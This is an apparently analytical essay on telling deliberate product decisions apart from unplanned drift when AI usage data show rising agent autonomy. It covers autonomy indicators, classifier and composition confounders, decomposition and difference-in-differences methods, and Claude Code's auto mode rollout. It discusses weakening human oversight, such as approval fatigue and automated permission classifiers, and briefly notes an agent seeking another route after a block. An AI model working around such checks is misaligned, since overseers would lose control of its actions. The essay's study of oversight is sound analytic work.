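# Telling product decisions from unplanned drift when usage data show rising AI autonomy

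## What autonomy indicators count, and what it means that no developer chose a rise

An autonomy indicator is a number that researchers draw from AI companies' usage data as a sign of autonomy, the degree to which an AI system works without human direction or checking in actual use. Several published indicators have been rising. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that the longest stretches of unbroken work by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, nearly doubled in three months. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the heaviest users on OpenAI's staff ran Codex, the company's tool for coding and other work, for nearly 88% more time per day in June 2026 than in early April. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) put the hours of interactive AI work inside that company at six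 times the employees' own hours by August.

If a developer's chart shows unattended work rising for eight months, the rise could have several causes. The company may have changed what it counts, gained different customers, launched a feature for long jobs, or changed a setting for everyone. The newest model may be better at keeping a task going, or users may be watching less closely. Another firm may have wrapped the model in software that keeps restarting it, or a change in training may have unintentionally made the model less likely to stop and ask. Any of these would produce roughly the same line, and several could happen in the same month. Only some of them involve anyone at the company deciding that its AI should work with less supervision.

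### What happens in a turn

The model is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. People mostly use it through a product, such as ChatGPT or Claude Code, but companies can also send it requests from their own software through a programming interface, or API. To do anything beyond writing text, a model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory or a loop that keeps it working. Products have a scaffold built in, and outsiders write others.

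"Agent" is harder to define. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no accepted definition. Among leading developers, OpenAI stresses that the system completes tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own steps and tool use. For its usage study, Anthropic defined an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, which is easier to count.

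Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The model responds with a tool call, an output that triggers a tool to run, and the tool opens a file. The scaffold passes the file's contents back to the model, which issues another call to edit the file, then another to run the test, and so on until it stops. Everything from the user's message until the model stops is one turn. How much of the turn the user sees depends on settings, which most newcomers leave at the default. At the time of Anthropic's study, Claude Code required the user to approve each action by default, but users could switch on auto-approve to let the agent act without asking.

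### What each indicator counts and misses

Anthropic measures turn duration as the clock time from when Claude starts working until it stops, whether because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted. A faster model does the same work in less time, so duration can fall without any change in supervision. One fast mode that Anthropic sells produces output 2.5 times as quickly as the ordinary version of the same model. Subagents also shorten turns by splitting a job and working in parallel, while harder assignments lengthen them. The choice of turns to chart also matters. Anthropic's rising line tracks the 99.9th percentile, the duration that one turn in a thousand exceeds, while the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

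OpenAI's nearest equivalent is daily runtime, the total active time of all the turns a user starts in a day. Johnston and colleagues counted pauses of up to 30 minutes and dropped longer ones, which often mean that the agent is waiting for its user. Overlapping turns count in full, which is how employees at the 99th percentile reached about 71 hours of agent work in an average day. Someone who runs three agents for an hour each therefore has the same daily runtime as someone who leaves one agent alone for three hours, though only the second person lets a single agent work for that long. The measure also excludes batch scripts, which presumably run with nobody watching.

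Actions per prompt measures autonomy without relying on elapsed time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which each prompt set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Some evidence suggests the count tracks delegation. A classifier in the study attributed each meaningful decision to the user or to Claude, and separated planning (what to do) from execution (how to do it). People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. But the count is crude, because reading a file counts as much as deleting one, and a model that needs six attempts at an edit scores higher than one that needs a single attempt.

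The auto-approve share is the proportion of sessions in which the user has waived approval. It records a setting, not how closely the user is paying attention. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026), a practitioner's guide, describes approval fatigue, in which every permission request starts to feel the same whatever it is for. A user who clicks through every request in this state still counts as supervising, while a user with auto-approve on may be reading every line as it scrolls past. Claude Code's auto mode doesn't fit the older distinction between approving each action and waiving approval, because an automated check reviews each action in the user's place.

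Interruptions are the times a user stops the agent in the middle of a turn. A fall in interruptions can reflect growing trust, but it can also happen because users are approving each step beforehand and have little need to interrupt. Anthropic found that experienced users both auto-approved more and interrupted more. Some interruptions are not corrections, since 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive, and 7% because users had received enough help to continue alone. Anthropic cannot count interruptions in API traffic because it cannot reliably join separate requests into sessions. Instead, it had Claude read the context of individual tool calls and judge whether a person was involved. Claude judged that a person was involved in 73% of calls, which Anthropic treats as an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected a human who was not there.

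Measuring the share of fully delegated requests requires sorting conversations by how the person works with the AI. In the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of usage reports, Anthropic (2026) used five types: directive (fully delegated), feedback loop, task iteration, validation and learning. The reports also split conversations more coarsely into augmentation, which Anthropic described in January as those where the user learns, iterates on a task or gets feedback, and automation, which covers the rest. Either share depends heavily on where the traffic comes from. In September 2025 Anthropic found automation patterns in 77% of business use through the API, against about half on Claude.ai, its chat site. When a script sends the requests, no user is at the keyboard to follow up, though somebody may still check the results later in another system that Anthropic can't see.

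Estimated human time is a guess about the size of the task a user requests. Johnston and colleagues had a classifier read users' prompts and estimate how long an experienced person would need without AI. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. This indicator doesn't measure whether the agent finished the job or how often the user stepped in. Because one such request in a month is enough to count a user, the share will rise if people merely send more requests of the same kinds as before.

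The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tracks tool downloads, a less direct measure of what users do. For *How are AI agents used?*, its researcher Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. He sorted them by whether they read data, analyse it or change something in the world. The last kind, action tools, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. However, a download is only an installation, and the agent may never call the tool. Stein explicitly distinguishes what an agent can reach from how autonomous it is, which depends on how someone has configured the system. For example, an agent with a payment tool may have to ask before each payment.

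### Autonomy and capability

A rise in an autonomy indicator does not necessarily mean a rise in capability, which is what a model can do when tested, whether or not users let it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the clearest argument for this. It keeps an imaginary agent's model, four tools, computer and task the same, and varies only the user's role. The task is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator does the research, while the agent offers search terms and summaries. A collaborator edits the agent's plan and takes over some of the steps. A consultant can comment but cannot take control. An approver hears from the agent only when it hits an obstacle, such as a login screen, or needs approval for a consequential step. An observer can read the log and press an emergency off-switch. The agent's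 autonomy ranges from almost none to complete across these five roles, although its capability stays the same.

Usage data offer some support. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) had a classifier score how much Claude decides on its own, from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in the chat app and Cowork, its agent for work other than programming. Better models explain only part of this gap, which was still 0.26 among conversations that ran on Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range model. For blog posts, the median conversation in chat and Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took a single prompt. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. That may be right, but people who use a programming tool to write a blog post are unusual, and differences between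 users likely explain some of the gap.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. Taken literally, this definition leaves almost no room for a rise that no developer chose. If users stop reading what they approve, the design hasn't changed, so by this definition autonomy hasn't either. In February Anthropic described autonomy in practice as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", and as a feature of a deployment that can't be determined from the system alone. Anthropic's account is better for interpreting usage data, because those data record how agents are used. Feng and colleagues' point that autonomy can change while capability stays the same still holds.

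### Four grades of choice

Developers make decisions all the time, so "nobody chose it" needs a more exact meaning. The easiest case is a rise the developer intended. Osmani lists features whose only purpose is to increase autonomy, including Goal mode in Codex, in which the agent plans, acts, tests and reviews in a cycle until it meets a stated condition. If turns get longer after such a launch, the feature is working as intended.

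A developer can also foresee a rise and accept it. Anthropic has known since at least its February study that people turn on auto-approve more often as they gain experience. In the same study, it argued against rules that would require approval of every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Whatever the company expected when it first shipped the setting, it has now foreseen further increases of this kind. A rise can therefore change grade without any change in its rate, because the company has learned of the trend.

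Decisions made for other reasons can also have unforeseen effects on autonomy indicators. The best published candidate is a decrease. Between two editions of the Economic Index, the automated share of conversations on Claude.ai fell by four points to 45%. Anthropic suggested afterwards that new features (file creation, lasting memory and reusable instructions) may have nudged people towards working alongside Claude, but gave no sign that the features were meant to change the share. A feature could also raise the share accidentally.

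The last case is a rise that follows from no developer decision beyond the original release. On 5 December 2024, someone published an unofficial tool that connects agents to Google Calendar. Anthropic added its own in April 2025 and OpenAI in August, as Stein records. Anything agents did in people's calendars through the unofficial tool in those months happened without a decision by either company.

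*Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, a management paper by Mintzberg and Waters (1985), treats deliberate and emergent strategy as the two ends of a continuum, with most of what organisations do lying somewhere between. The four grades blur in the same way, especially foresight, since an engineer may expect an effect without the people who approve the launch ever hearing about it. Unplanned drift is a lasting rise in autonomy that no developer aimed at or expected when making its decisions. It includes accidental effects and cases with no decision at all, but not a rise that the developer foresaw and tolerated.

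### Whose decision counts

Anthropic and OpenAI did not plan the calendar tool, but its author planned, wrote and published it. The same holds for any scaffold that an outside company builds to keep a model working overnight. The scaffold is that company's whole product, but the model's maker may learn of it from a rise in traffic. A claim that no developer chose a rise is therefore incomplete until it names the developers it covers. The claim that no one who builds any part of the system chose the rise is much stronger than the claim that the model's maker did not choose it, and an outside scaffold is enough to refute the stronger claim.

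Users complicate the question further because each of them chooses their own settings. In a product with 1,000 users, for example, 200 might have auto-approve on. If 20 more switch it on each month for their own reasons, the share doubles to 40% after ten months. That rise consists of 200 deliberate decisions, none of them about the overall share. Mintzberg and Waters call this a consensus strategy, in which people converge on a pattern that no one at the centre intended. They were writing about members of one organisation, who can talk to each other, but most users of an AI product never meet, and the company may be the only party that can see the total.

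When someone chose a rise, others can review that decision, because it has a date and a team that can be asked what it expected. An unplanned rise involves no such decision, so oversight schemes triggered by a change can miss it. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates capping the level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's model, prompts, tools or operating environment. Suppose an agent is certified for the level at which the user acts as approver, and its users gradually stop reading what they approve, a danger that Feng and colleagues also raise. The certificate stays valid because the developer has changed nothing, even though the users are now almost observers.

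## Changes in the measure, the users and the tasks

An autonomy indicator can rise even if every user and every model behaves as before. The company may have switched to a classifier that sorts the same conversations differently, or drawn its sample from an unusual week. New customers may delegate more than existing ones, or people may bring a different mix of tasks. Work can also move from one product to another, which changes the averages for both. An analyst has to account for these effects before asking whether a developer deliberately increased autonomy. In the published figures, they are sometimes as large as the changes they might explain.

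The Economic Index illustrates this well because it has sampled Claude.ai conversations five times since the end of 2024. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic found that directive (fully delegated) conversations had risen from 27% to 39% of the total in about eight months. It counts these as automation, along with feedback loops, in which the user also delegates the task but corrects Claude as needed. Automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that by November the directive share had fallen to 32% and augmentation led again.

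| Claude.ai sample | Directive | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |
| February 2026 | about 32% | 44% | 53% |

In the last row, the 53% comes from PPC Land, a marketing trade site, and the 44% from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a set of notes that copies out the report's tables. In the text of the March 2026 edition, Anthropic wrote only that augmentation had increased slightly. In the notes, feedback loops make up about 12% of conversations for newer and longer-standing users alike. Subtracting that from 44% leaves about 32% for directive conversations, so the directive share seems to have held steady over the winter. The series is hard to continue after that because in June Anthropic replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling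 and reported on chat together with Cowork, which is an agent and so likely to attract more delegation.

### New classifiers and new categories

The Economic Index uses a Claude model to assign each conversation to the type that fits best. Sonnet 3.7 classified the March 2025 data, Sonnet 4 the August data and Sonnet 4.5 the November data. Two models can classify the same conversation differently, so each switch could have changed the shares even if what people did stayed the same.

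Running both classifiers on the same conversations measures this effect directly, and Anthropic did so for August. Sonnet 4 classified 49% of the conversations as automation and Sonnet 3.7 classified 45%, a four-point difference due entirely to the classifier. January's automation share was 41%, so the rise since then is eight points with the newer classifier and four with the older one. This comparison is rough, because Sonnet 3.7 was the classifier for March and not necessarily for January. Still, it suggests that up to half of the headline rise in automation came from the change of classifier. The rest of the rise looks more reliable, because directive conversations also rose significantly under the older classifier.

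Anthropic didn't examine the fall in November in the same way. It noted the switch to Sonnet 4.5 and said that such effects tend to be modest, but automation fell by four points, which is as large as the gap the previous switch produced. Directive conversations fell by seven points and automation by four, so feedback loops must have grown by about three. This shift would occur if the classifier had become slightly more likely to count a user's follow-up as feedback, or if users had started to correct Claude more often. Running the August conversations through Sonnet 4.5 would distinguish between these explanations. Without that test, the reversal is weak evidence that people on Claude.ai became more hands-on.

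Anthropic described the November shift as broad-based, which does little to identify its cause. A change that appears in nearly every occupation is unlikely to come from a change in the mix of occupations, but a new classifier would produce the same pattern because it scores every conversation. Analysts can identify a classifier effect by checking whether the change appears in full at the switch and disappears when they rescore the old data with the new classifier.

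Changing the categories can have the same effect as changing the classifier. The Index matches conversations to O\*NET, a US government catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. Anthropic reported in February that computing tasks' share of Claude.ai conversations had fallen by 18% since August, from about 37%, which would leave roughly 30%. But the published shares were 34% for November and 35% for February. The likely explanation is that, according to a footnote, the 35% uses the 2019 version of the occupation codes, while earlier editions used the 2010 version. Anyone who directly compared the November and February percentages would get the direction of the trend wrong.

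A stable classifier can still measure something other than autonomy. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French. The request is directive but leaves Claude little to decide, so Anthropic added a separate autonomy score from 1 to 5. Between November and February this score rose from 3.38 to 3.41, according to PPC Land, while automation fell by a point. The rise is statistically significant, as almost any difference would be in a sample of a million conversations. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but statistical significance does not show whether the users, the tasks or the classifier changed.

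### Unusual weeks

Until June 2026, each edition drew on about a week of conversations, and usage varies from week to week. Anthropic found that personal use makes up around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, so a sample with an extra Sunday would contain a larger share of personal use. The November and February samples both ran from a Thursday to the following Thursday, so differences between weekdays and weekends shouldn't distort the comparison between them.

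Seasons are harder to match. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April 2026 as on an average day in May, so a sample from that week would have overstated how much people use Claude for taxes. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations in February, when many students were on winter break. To check how much of the fall was seasonal, Anthropic compared countries. Coursework dropped by 12 percentage points where most students were on holiday and by 5 points where term was in session. The holidays can't explain the 5-point drop, which must have another cause, such as the influx of casual users that month.

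Continuous sampling removes most of these problems for future data, because an analyst can compare one April with the next. But switching to it makes the new data hard to compare with earlier data. The standard remedy is to run both sampling rules for an overlapping period and measure how much their results differ.

### Different users and different tasks

In February, Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements came out during the sampling period and brought in many first-time users. Newer users delegate more on Claude.ai. According to Business Data Solutions, those who signed up within the past six months were directive in 38.1% of conversations, compared with 29.4% for longer-standing users. A wave of sign-ups can therefore raise the directive share even if nobody changes their habits.

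This effect has a limit. With a gap of 8.7 points, every 10-point increase in the newcomers' share of conversations adds just under one point to the directive share. Even an unrealistic complete turnover from experienced users to newcomers would add only 8.7 points, while the actual rise between January and August 2025 was 12 points. So unless the gap was much wider in 2025, the arrival of newcomers can't account for the whole rise. This limit doesn't cover the effect of other ways in which people who joined in 2025 could have differed from earlier users, such as occupation or country.

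In the September report, Anthropic checked whether directive use had risen only because people were bringing more of the tasks they had always delegated. It found the shift in a wide range of occupational categories and concluded that people had genuinely changed how they interact with Claude.

This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that one highly automated occupation came to dominate the sample. It is weaker evidence against changes in the mix of tasks within an occupation. Between the first report and August, creating new code grew from 4.1% to 8.6% of Claude.ai tasks, while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. If people have always handed over new programs more readily than bug fixes, directive use would rise within computing even if nobody changed how they handle either task. Other occupations could contain similar shifts. The check also covers only tasks, and according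 to the main text of the same report, a changed user base may be behind the rise.

### Separating composition from behaviour

Evelyn Kitagawa, an American sociologist and demographer, published a standard way of dividing up such changes in 1955. It needs each group's share of the total and its rate, at two dates:

change in the average = sum of (change in group's share × group's mean rate) + sum of (group's mean share × change in group's rate)

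"Mean" here is the average of the values at the two dates. The part with the changing shares is the composition effect, a change in an average caused by a different mix of users or tasks. The part with the changing rates is the change within the groups, which in usage data usually means a change in behaviour.

In an invented example, newcomers' share of sessions on a coding product grows from 50% to 75%. Over the same period, the share of sessions in which users switch on auto-approve rises from 20% to 24% for newcomers and from 40% to 48% for experienced users.

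| Group | Share of sessions | Auto-approve rate | Composition (points) | Behaviour (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 50% → 75% | 20% → 24% | 25 × 0.22 = +5.5 | 0.625 × 4 = +2.5 |
| Experienced | 50% → 25% | 40% → 48% | −25 × 0.44 = −11.0 | 0.375 × 8 = +3.0 |
| Total | 100% → 100% | 30% → 30% | −5.5 | +5.5 |

Both groups became a fifth more likely to let the agent act without asking, but the overall rate is 30% at both dates because many cautious new users joined. Someone who looked only at the overall rate would conclude that nothing had changed. A change in the mix of users may also be part of why the longest turns in Claude Code got shorter as its user base doubled.

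Using the starting rates and starting shares instead of the midpoints would put composition at −5 points and behaviour at +6, leaving −1 point unexplained. This remainder exists because the groups changed size and behaviour at the same time, and it doesn't clearly belong to either change. Kitagawa's midpoints split it evenly between the two, a sensible convention that makes the two parts add up exactly.

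In *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, Vaupel and Canudas Romo proved a similar formula for averages that change continuously and applied it to the average age at childbearing, among other things. Their version would suit a company that samples its traffic every day, since it can show whether composition or behaviour was changing the average at any given moment.

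Anthropic has published a split of this sort, but it compares two products, not two dates. Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher on autonomy than chat or Cowork conversations. About two thirds of that gap (roughly 0.25 points) is because people delegate more when they do the same tasks in Claude Code. The remaining third (roughly 0.12 points) is because people use Claude Code to make different things, such as more of the apps and websites that leave many choices open.

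The same calculation for the directive series would need each group's share and rate in both August and November, with one classifier scoring both months. Grouping by country probably wouldn't explain much. Low-adoption countries delegate more even after adjusting for differences in tasks, but Anthropic found that the gaps in usage between countries were essentially unchanged over those three months.

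### Work that moves between products

Programming has been moving from Claude.ai to the API. Anthropic reported in March that the share of computing tasks had fallen by 18% on Claude.ai and risen by 14% in the API since August 2025. Claude Code has grown to a large share of the sampled API traffic. This shift can make chat look less autonomous while total autonomy rises.

Suppose people bring 100 tasks to a chat product. They fully delegate 24 of the 40 coding tasks and 18 of the 60 other tasks, so the delegated share is 42%. Then 20 of the coding tasks move to Claude Code, including 12 that people used to delegate in chat. In Claude Code, they delegate 18 of the 20. Chat is left with 80 tasks, 30 of them delegated, so its share falls to 37.5%, while the share across both products rises to 48%. An analyst with only the chat data would report a decline in automation even though delegation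 grew overall.

The example works only because people had delegated the departing tasks more often than the average chat task. If they had supervised those tasks closely, losing them would have made chat look more autonomous. In November, software development requests on Claude.ai scored about 3.5 for autonomy, near the overall average, so losing a typical set of them would barely change that average. But the jobs that leave are probably not typical, since people who want to hand over a whole programming job have the most reason to switch to a coding agent. It is not known how much of the fall in directive conversations this explains.

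The receiving product's figures can also be misleading. Each API record is one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. Claude Code breaks a job into many such calls, so one long unattended job can add many records to the sample, and the classifier has to judge each one without seeing the rest. Anthropic found that automation in API traffic fell sharply between November and February, just as more agentic coding arrived there. PPC Land attributes the decrease to how workflows are classified. If that is right, measured automation fell partly because the traffic included more agentic work.

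Some work is missing from the Index because it covers only requests that go directly to Anthropic, and customers can also reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud Vertex. If a company with a heavily automated workload switches to one of those, the automated share of the remaining traffic falls even though the company's use of Claude hasn't changed. Analysts can correct for this by following the same customers across every product where the data allow it, and by counting whole jobs instead of calls.

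### Where a change sits and why it happened

A decomposition depends on how the analyst draws the groups. If a programmer stops using chat and gives the same work to Claude Code with less supervision, her move counts as composition when the groups are products, but as behaviour when they are types of user. Similarly, if users are grouped by experience, a newcomer who passes the six-month mark and starts to auto-approve moves into a group with a higher auto-approval rate, so part of what she learned may be counted as composition. A change attributed only to composition can therefore include changes in how individual people work.

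Analysts can also mistake a strong predictor for a cause of change. *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a U.S. Census Bureau manual for this kind of analysis, uses poverty as an example. Race may predict very well who is poor, yet changes in the racial mix may explain almost none of the difference in poverty rates between two years, because the mix hardly changed. In usage data, account age could predict delegation just as well and still contribute nothing to a rise if the balance of old and new users stayed the same.

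The behaviour data don't identify what caused a change. Anthropic offered three explanations for the rise to August: models had become better at producing what users want on the first attempt, users had learned to trust Claude with complete tasks, or the user base had changed. It checked the classifier and the mix of occupations, but tested none of these explanations. The March 2026 edition gave some evidence against learning as the cause, because longer-standing users delegated less on Claude.ai. Anthropic said that this pushes back against its earlier hypothesis. The evidence isn't decisive, since people who gave up on Claude are missing from the data and early adopters may always have worked differently.

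Anthropic suggested that new features may have caused the fall in November, but it reported no comparison between people who used file creation, memory or Skills (reusable instructions) and people who didn't. It also offered this explanation only after the fall, and the same features could just as easily have made conversations more directive, because an assistant that can produce a finished file and remembers its user's preferences needs fewer follow-up messages.

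A full Kitagawa decomposition wouldn't have settled either question. If delegation rises by five points in every group, the formula attributes all five to behaviour, whether the cause was a better model, a new default, more trusting users or an unintended effect of training.

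## Product launches and changed defaults

A new default is usually the easiest cause to trace, because the company knows when it made the change and which users received it. If the change raised autonomy, the indicator should jump or start rising faster on that date, and only among those users. A rise that began two months earlier, or that is just as large among users who kept the old default, needs another explanation.

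A sudden jump in usage data doesn't by itself show what caused it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter on the software industry, reports figures from Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. In one month, the share of Cursor's users who let agents commit code (save it to the project's history) without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40%. The jump coincided with the release of Opus 4.7, a new Anthropic model, but a change in the editor or in employers' policies could have had the same effect. Splitting the users by model would help distinguish these explanations. If people who stayed on older models made the same jump in the same month, Opus 4.7 is unlikely to be the main cause.

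### Separating a jump from a trend

When everyone receives a change at once, the usual method is an interrupted time series, which extends the old trend past the date of the change and compares it with what happened:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + εₜ

Yₜ is the indicator in week t, and T is the week of the change. Dₜ is 0 before T and 1 from T onwards, so the two terms that contain it are zero before the change. β₀ is the starting level, and β₁ is the weekly trend before the change. β₂ is the jump at the change, and β₃ is the difference between the weekly trend after the change and the trend before it. εₜ is the week-to-week variation that the line doesn't capture.

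Suppose 20% of sessions on a coding product are unattended, meaning no person approves the individual actions, and the share grows by half a point a week. At that rate it would reach 30% by week 20. The company changes a default that week, and the share is 60% instead and then grows by 1.5 points a week. The jump (β₂) is 30 points, and the change in slope (β₃) is one point a week. By week 30 the share is 75%. The old trend would have taken it to 35%, so the method's estimate of the new default's effect is 40 points.

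This attribution holds only if the old trend would have continued in a straight line and nothing else happened after week 20. The longer an analyst waits, the more likely it is that something else has happened, but some effects take time to appear. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* describes a lag of four to six weeks before Cursor's users began giving improved models more complex tasks. An analyst who looked only at the first week after a launch would miss an effect like that.

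### The auto mode rollout

Claude Code's auto mode is a good case for these methods because Anthropic introduced it in dated stages. Anthropic explained in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that people couldn't start a large task and walk away under the old default of manual approval. In auto mode, a classifier allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude usually looks for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

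| Date in 2026 | Stage | Who it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Research preview | Team plan, with Enterprise and API users due to follow within days |
| 18–22 May | Available as an option | Pro plan |
| 1–5 June | Available as an option | Customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms |
| 10 July | General availability | All Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Default for new sessions | Pro, Max and Team plans |
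| Late October | Default for new sessions in most Claude apps | Pro, Max and Team plans |

Pro and Max are subscriptions for individuals, while Team and Enterprise are for organisations. The May and June rows come from Anthropic's release notes, *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* and *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026*. Anthropic announced on 22 October that the last stage would take place the following week.

Anthropic gave its reasons for the August switch a week beforehand, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users were approving 97% of permission prompts, which suggested that many users clicked without reading. Auto mode would also let Claude work for longer stretches and make it more practical to leave a model running for hours on a large task. The announcement is therefore a decision record, a dated document stating what a developer changed and what effect it expected. If turns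 got longer on these plans because of the switch, Anthropic intended the increase. But Anthropic didn't say how large an increase it expected, so outsiders can't tell whether a rise of 40 points in unattended sessions would be what it expected or several times as much.

Anthropic also argued that the change would make users safer. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, it swapped one permission prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than people who are. Still, their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. Auto mode could well be safer than manual approval and still raise autonomy, because a person no longer checks each action.

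For Enterprise and API users, auto mode was opt-in at first to give administrators time to review it. Anthropic planned to make it their default within about a month. In late October the company was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before their organisations' default changed, so at least part of the switch seems to have come later than planned. Auto mode has since become the default in Claude Code. Anthropic's documentation lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on all plans from version 2.1.283, and *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026), a blog post of 23 November, describes it as the default on every plan. Because the change came with a software version, organisations that install updates late also switched late.

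### Comparing the plans

For at least a few weeks after 14 August, then, the rollout created two groups. People on the Pro, Max and Team plans who had never set a default started new sessions in auto mode. Enterprise and API users kept manual approval unless they or their administrators chose otherwise. A difference-in-differences calculation uses the second group to estimate what would have happened to the first without the switch:

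effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

The effect of the change is (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀), where A is the indicator's average among users who received the change, B is its average among users who didn't, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after the change. Suppose the share of unattended sessions rises from 30% to 75% on the switched plans, and from 30% to 38% among Enterprise and API users. The effect is 45 − 8 = 37 points. An interrupted time series in which the old trend adds five points would give an estimate of 40. Because the share rose by eight points in the comparison group, something else, perhaps a better model, was probably raising it in both groups.

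The calculation assumes that both groups' figures would have risen by the same number of points if the default had not changed. This may not hold for auto mode. Users who had pinned a default kept it, so dropping them from the switched plans leaves people who never touched the setting. An analyst would also have to drop users who had pinned a default from the Enterprise and API group, or the comparison would be between passive users and a mix of both kinds. Even then, hobbyists on a Pro plan and engineers at a large company may respond differently to a new model or a summer holiday.

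Early adopters complicate the comparison in both groups. Garner Health had already made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Customers like this can't show what happens without the change because they have already made it. On the switched plans, the keenest users had been able to opt in for weeks or months, so the August switch mostly moved people who were less interested or hadn't heard of auto mode. The comparison would therefore measure the default's effect on those people, which could be much smaller than auto mode's effect on someone who sought it out.

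The groups also overlap. A developer who gets used to auto mode on a personal Pro plan may turn it on at work, where her employer has an Enterprise plan. This spillover raises the comparison group's share and makes the measured effect too small.

Anthropic made other changes close to the switch. On 7 August it stopped charging users on the affected plans for the classifier's tokens, so part of any effect could come from the lower cost. Ishikawa (2026) reports in *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* that the 10 July release changed the default model to Opus 4.8 for customers on AWS and Vertex, which disturbs the baseline for part of the comparison group. Anthropic also merged chat and Cowork, in September for Pro and Max users and on 23 October for Enterprise, according to *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026). That could move work into or out of Claude Code at different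 times on different plans. The Enterprise switch then ended the comparison. The cleanest period is probably the few weeks from 14 August to the September merger.

Some people on the switched plans didn't get the new default right away. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists a fix for new installations whose first session started in the old mode instead of auto mode. It is better to keep those sessions with the switched plans and accept a slightly low estimate of the default's effect. Moving them to the comparison group would defeat the purpose of the design, because the groups would then depend on what happened to each user and not on the plan.

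Anthropic doesn't appear to have published this comparison, or any other estimate of how much the new default changed turn duration or the share of unattended sessions.

### Pull requests and the auto-approve share

Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise adopters, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). This doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference, because these users chose to turn it on. If they were already shipping ten pull requests a week while their colleagues shipped eight, the whole 25% gap existed before they adopted auto mode. Comparing adopters with their own past output would remove that problem, but it wouldn't rule out that people turn on auto mode when they have a large project to finish.

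Researchers can reduce the first problem by pairing each adopter with a similar non-adopter and following both. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) used matched controls for open-source projects that adopted coding agents at different times. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) also applied difference-in-differences to projects that adopted Cursor. Matching works for things researchers can observe, such as past activity, but it doesn't help much with why a team adopted an agent in a particular week. A changed default is better in this respect because the company, rather than the user, picks the date.

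Even a real 25% increase would be weak evidence about supervision. A team can open more pull requests by splitting its work into smaller pieces, and the count doesn't show how many of them anyone reviewed. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, a 2026 study of Claude Code pull requests, found that authors merged 95% of the sampled requests themselves and that 90% had no approval from any other account.

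The auto-approve share has a different problem, because it is defined by approval prompts that auto mode removes. Suppose we sample 100 sessions on an invented product before the switch and 100 after. Before, users approve actions by hand in 70 sessions, bypass all checks in 25 and use auto mode in 5. Afterwards, the numbers are 20, 10 and 70. The share rises from 30% to 80% if auto mode counts as a form of auto-approve, but falls from 25% to 10% if only sessions without any checks count.

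Switching to auto mode affects oversight differently depending on what people used before. Those who gave up manual approval lost a human check, while those who had been bypassing approval gained an automated one. Gusto, a payroll company, for example, adopted auto mode because permission prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely. Publishing separate shares for manual approval, automated checks and no checks would make usage data easier to interpret across the switch.

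Removing prompts may also change the measured turn duration even if the work stays the same. If the timer runs while a prompt is unanswered, removing prompts makes turns look shorter. If a prompt ends the turn, removing prompts merges several short turns into a long one. Comparing durations before and after 14 August therefore requires knowing how the product's logs treat prompts.

### Cursor's change of default

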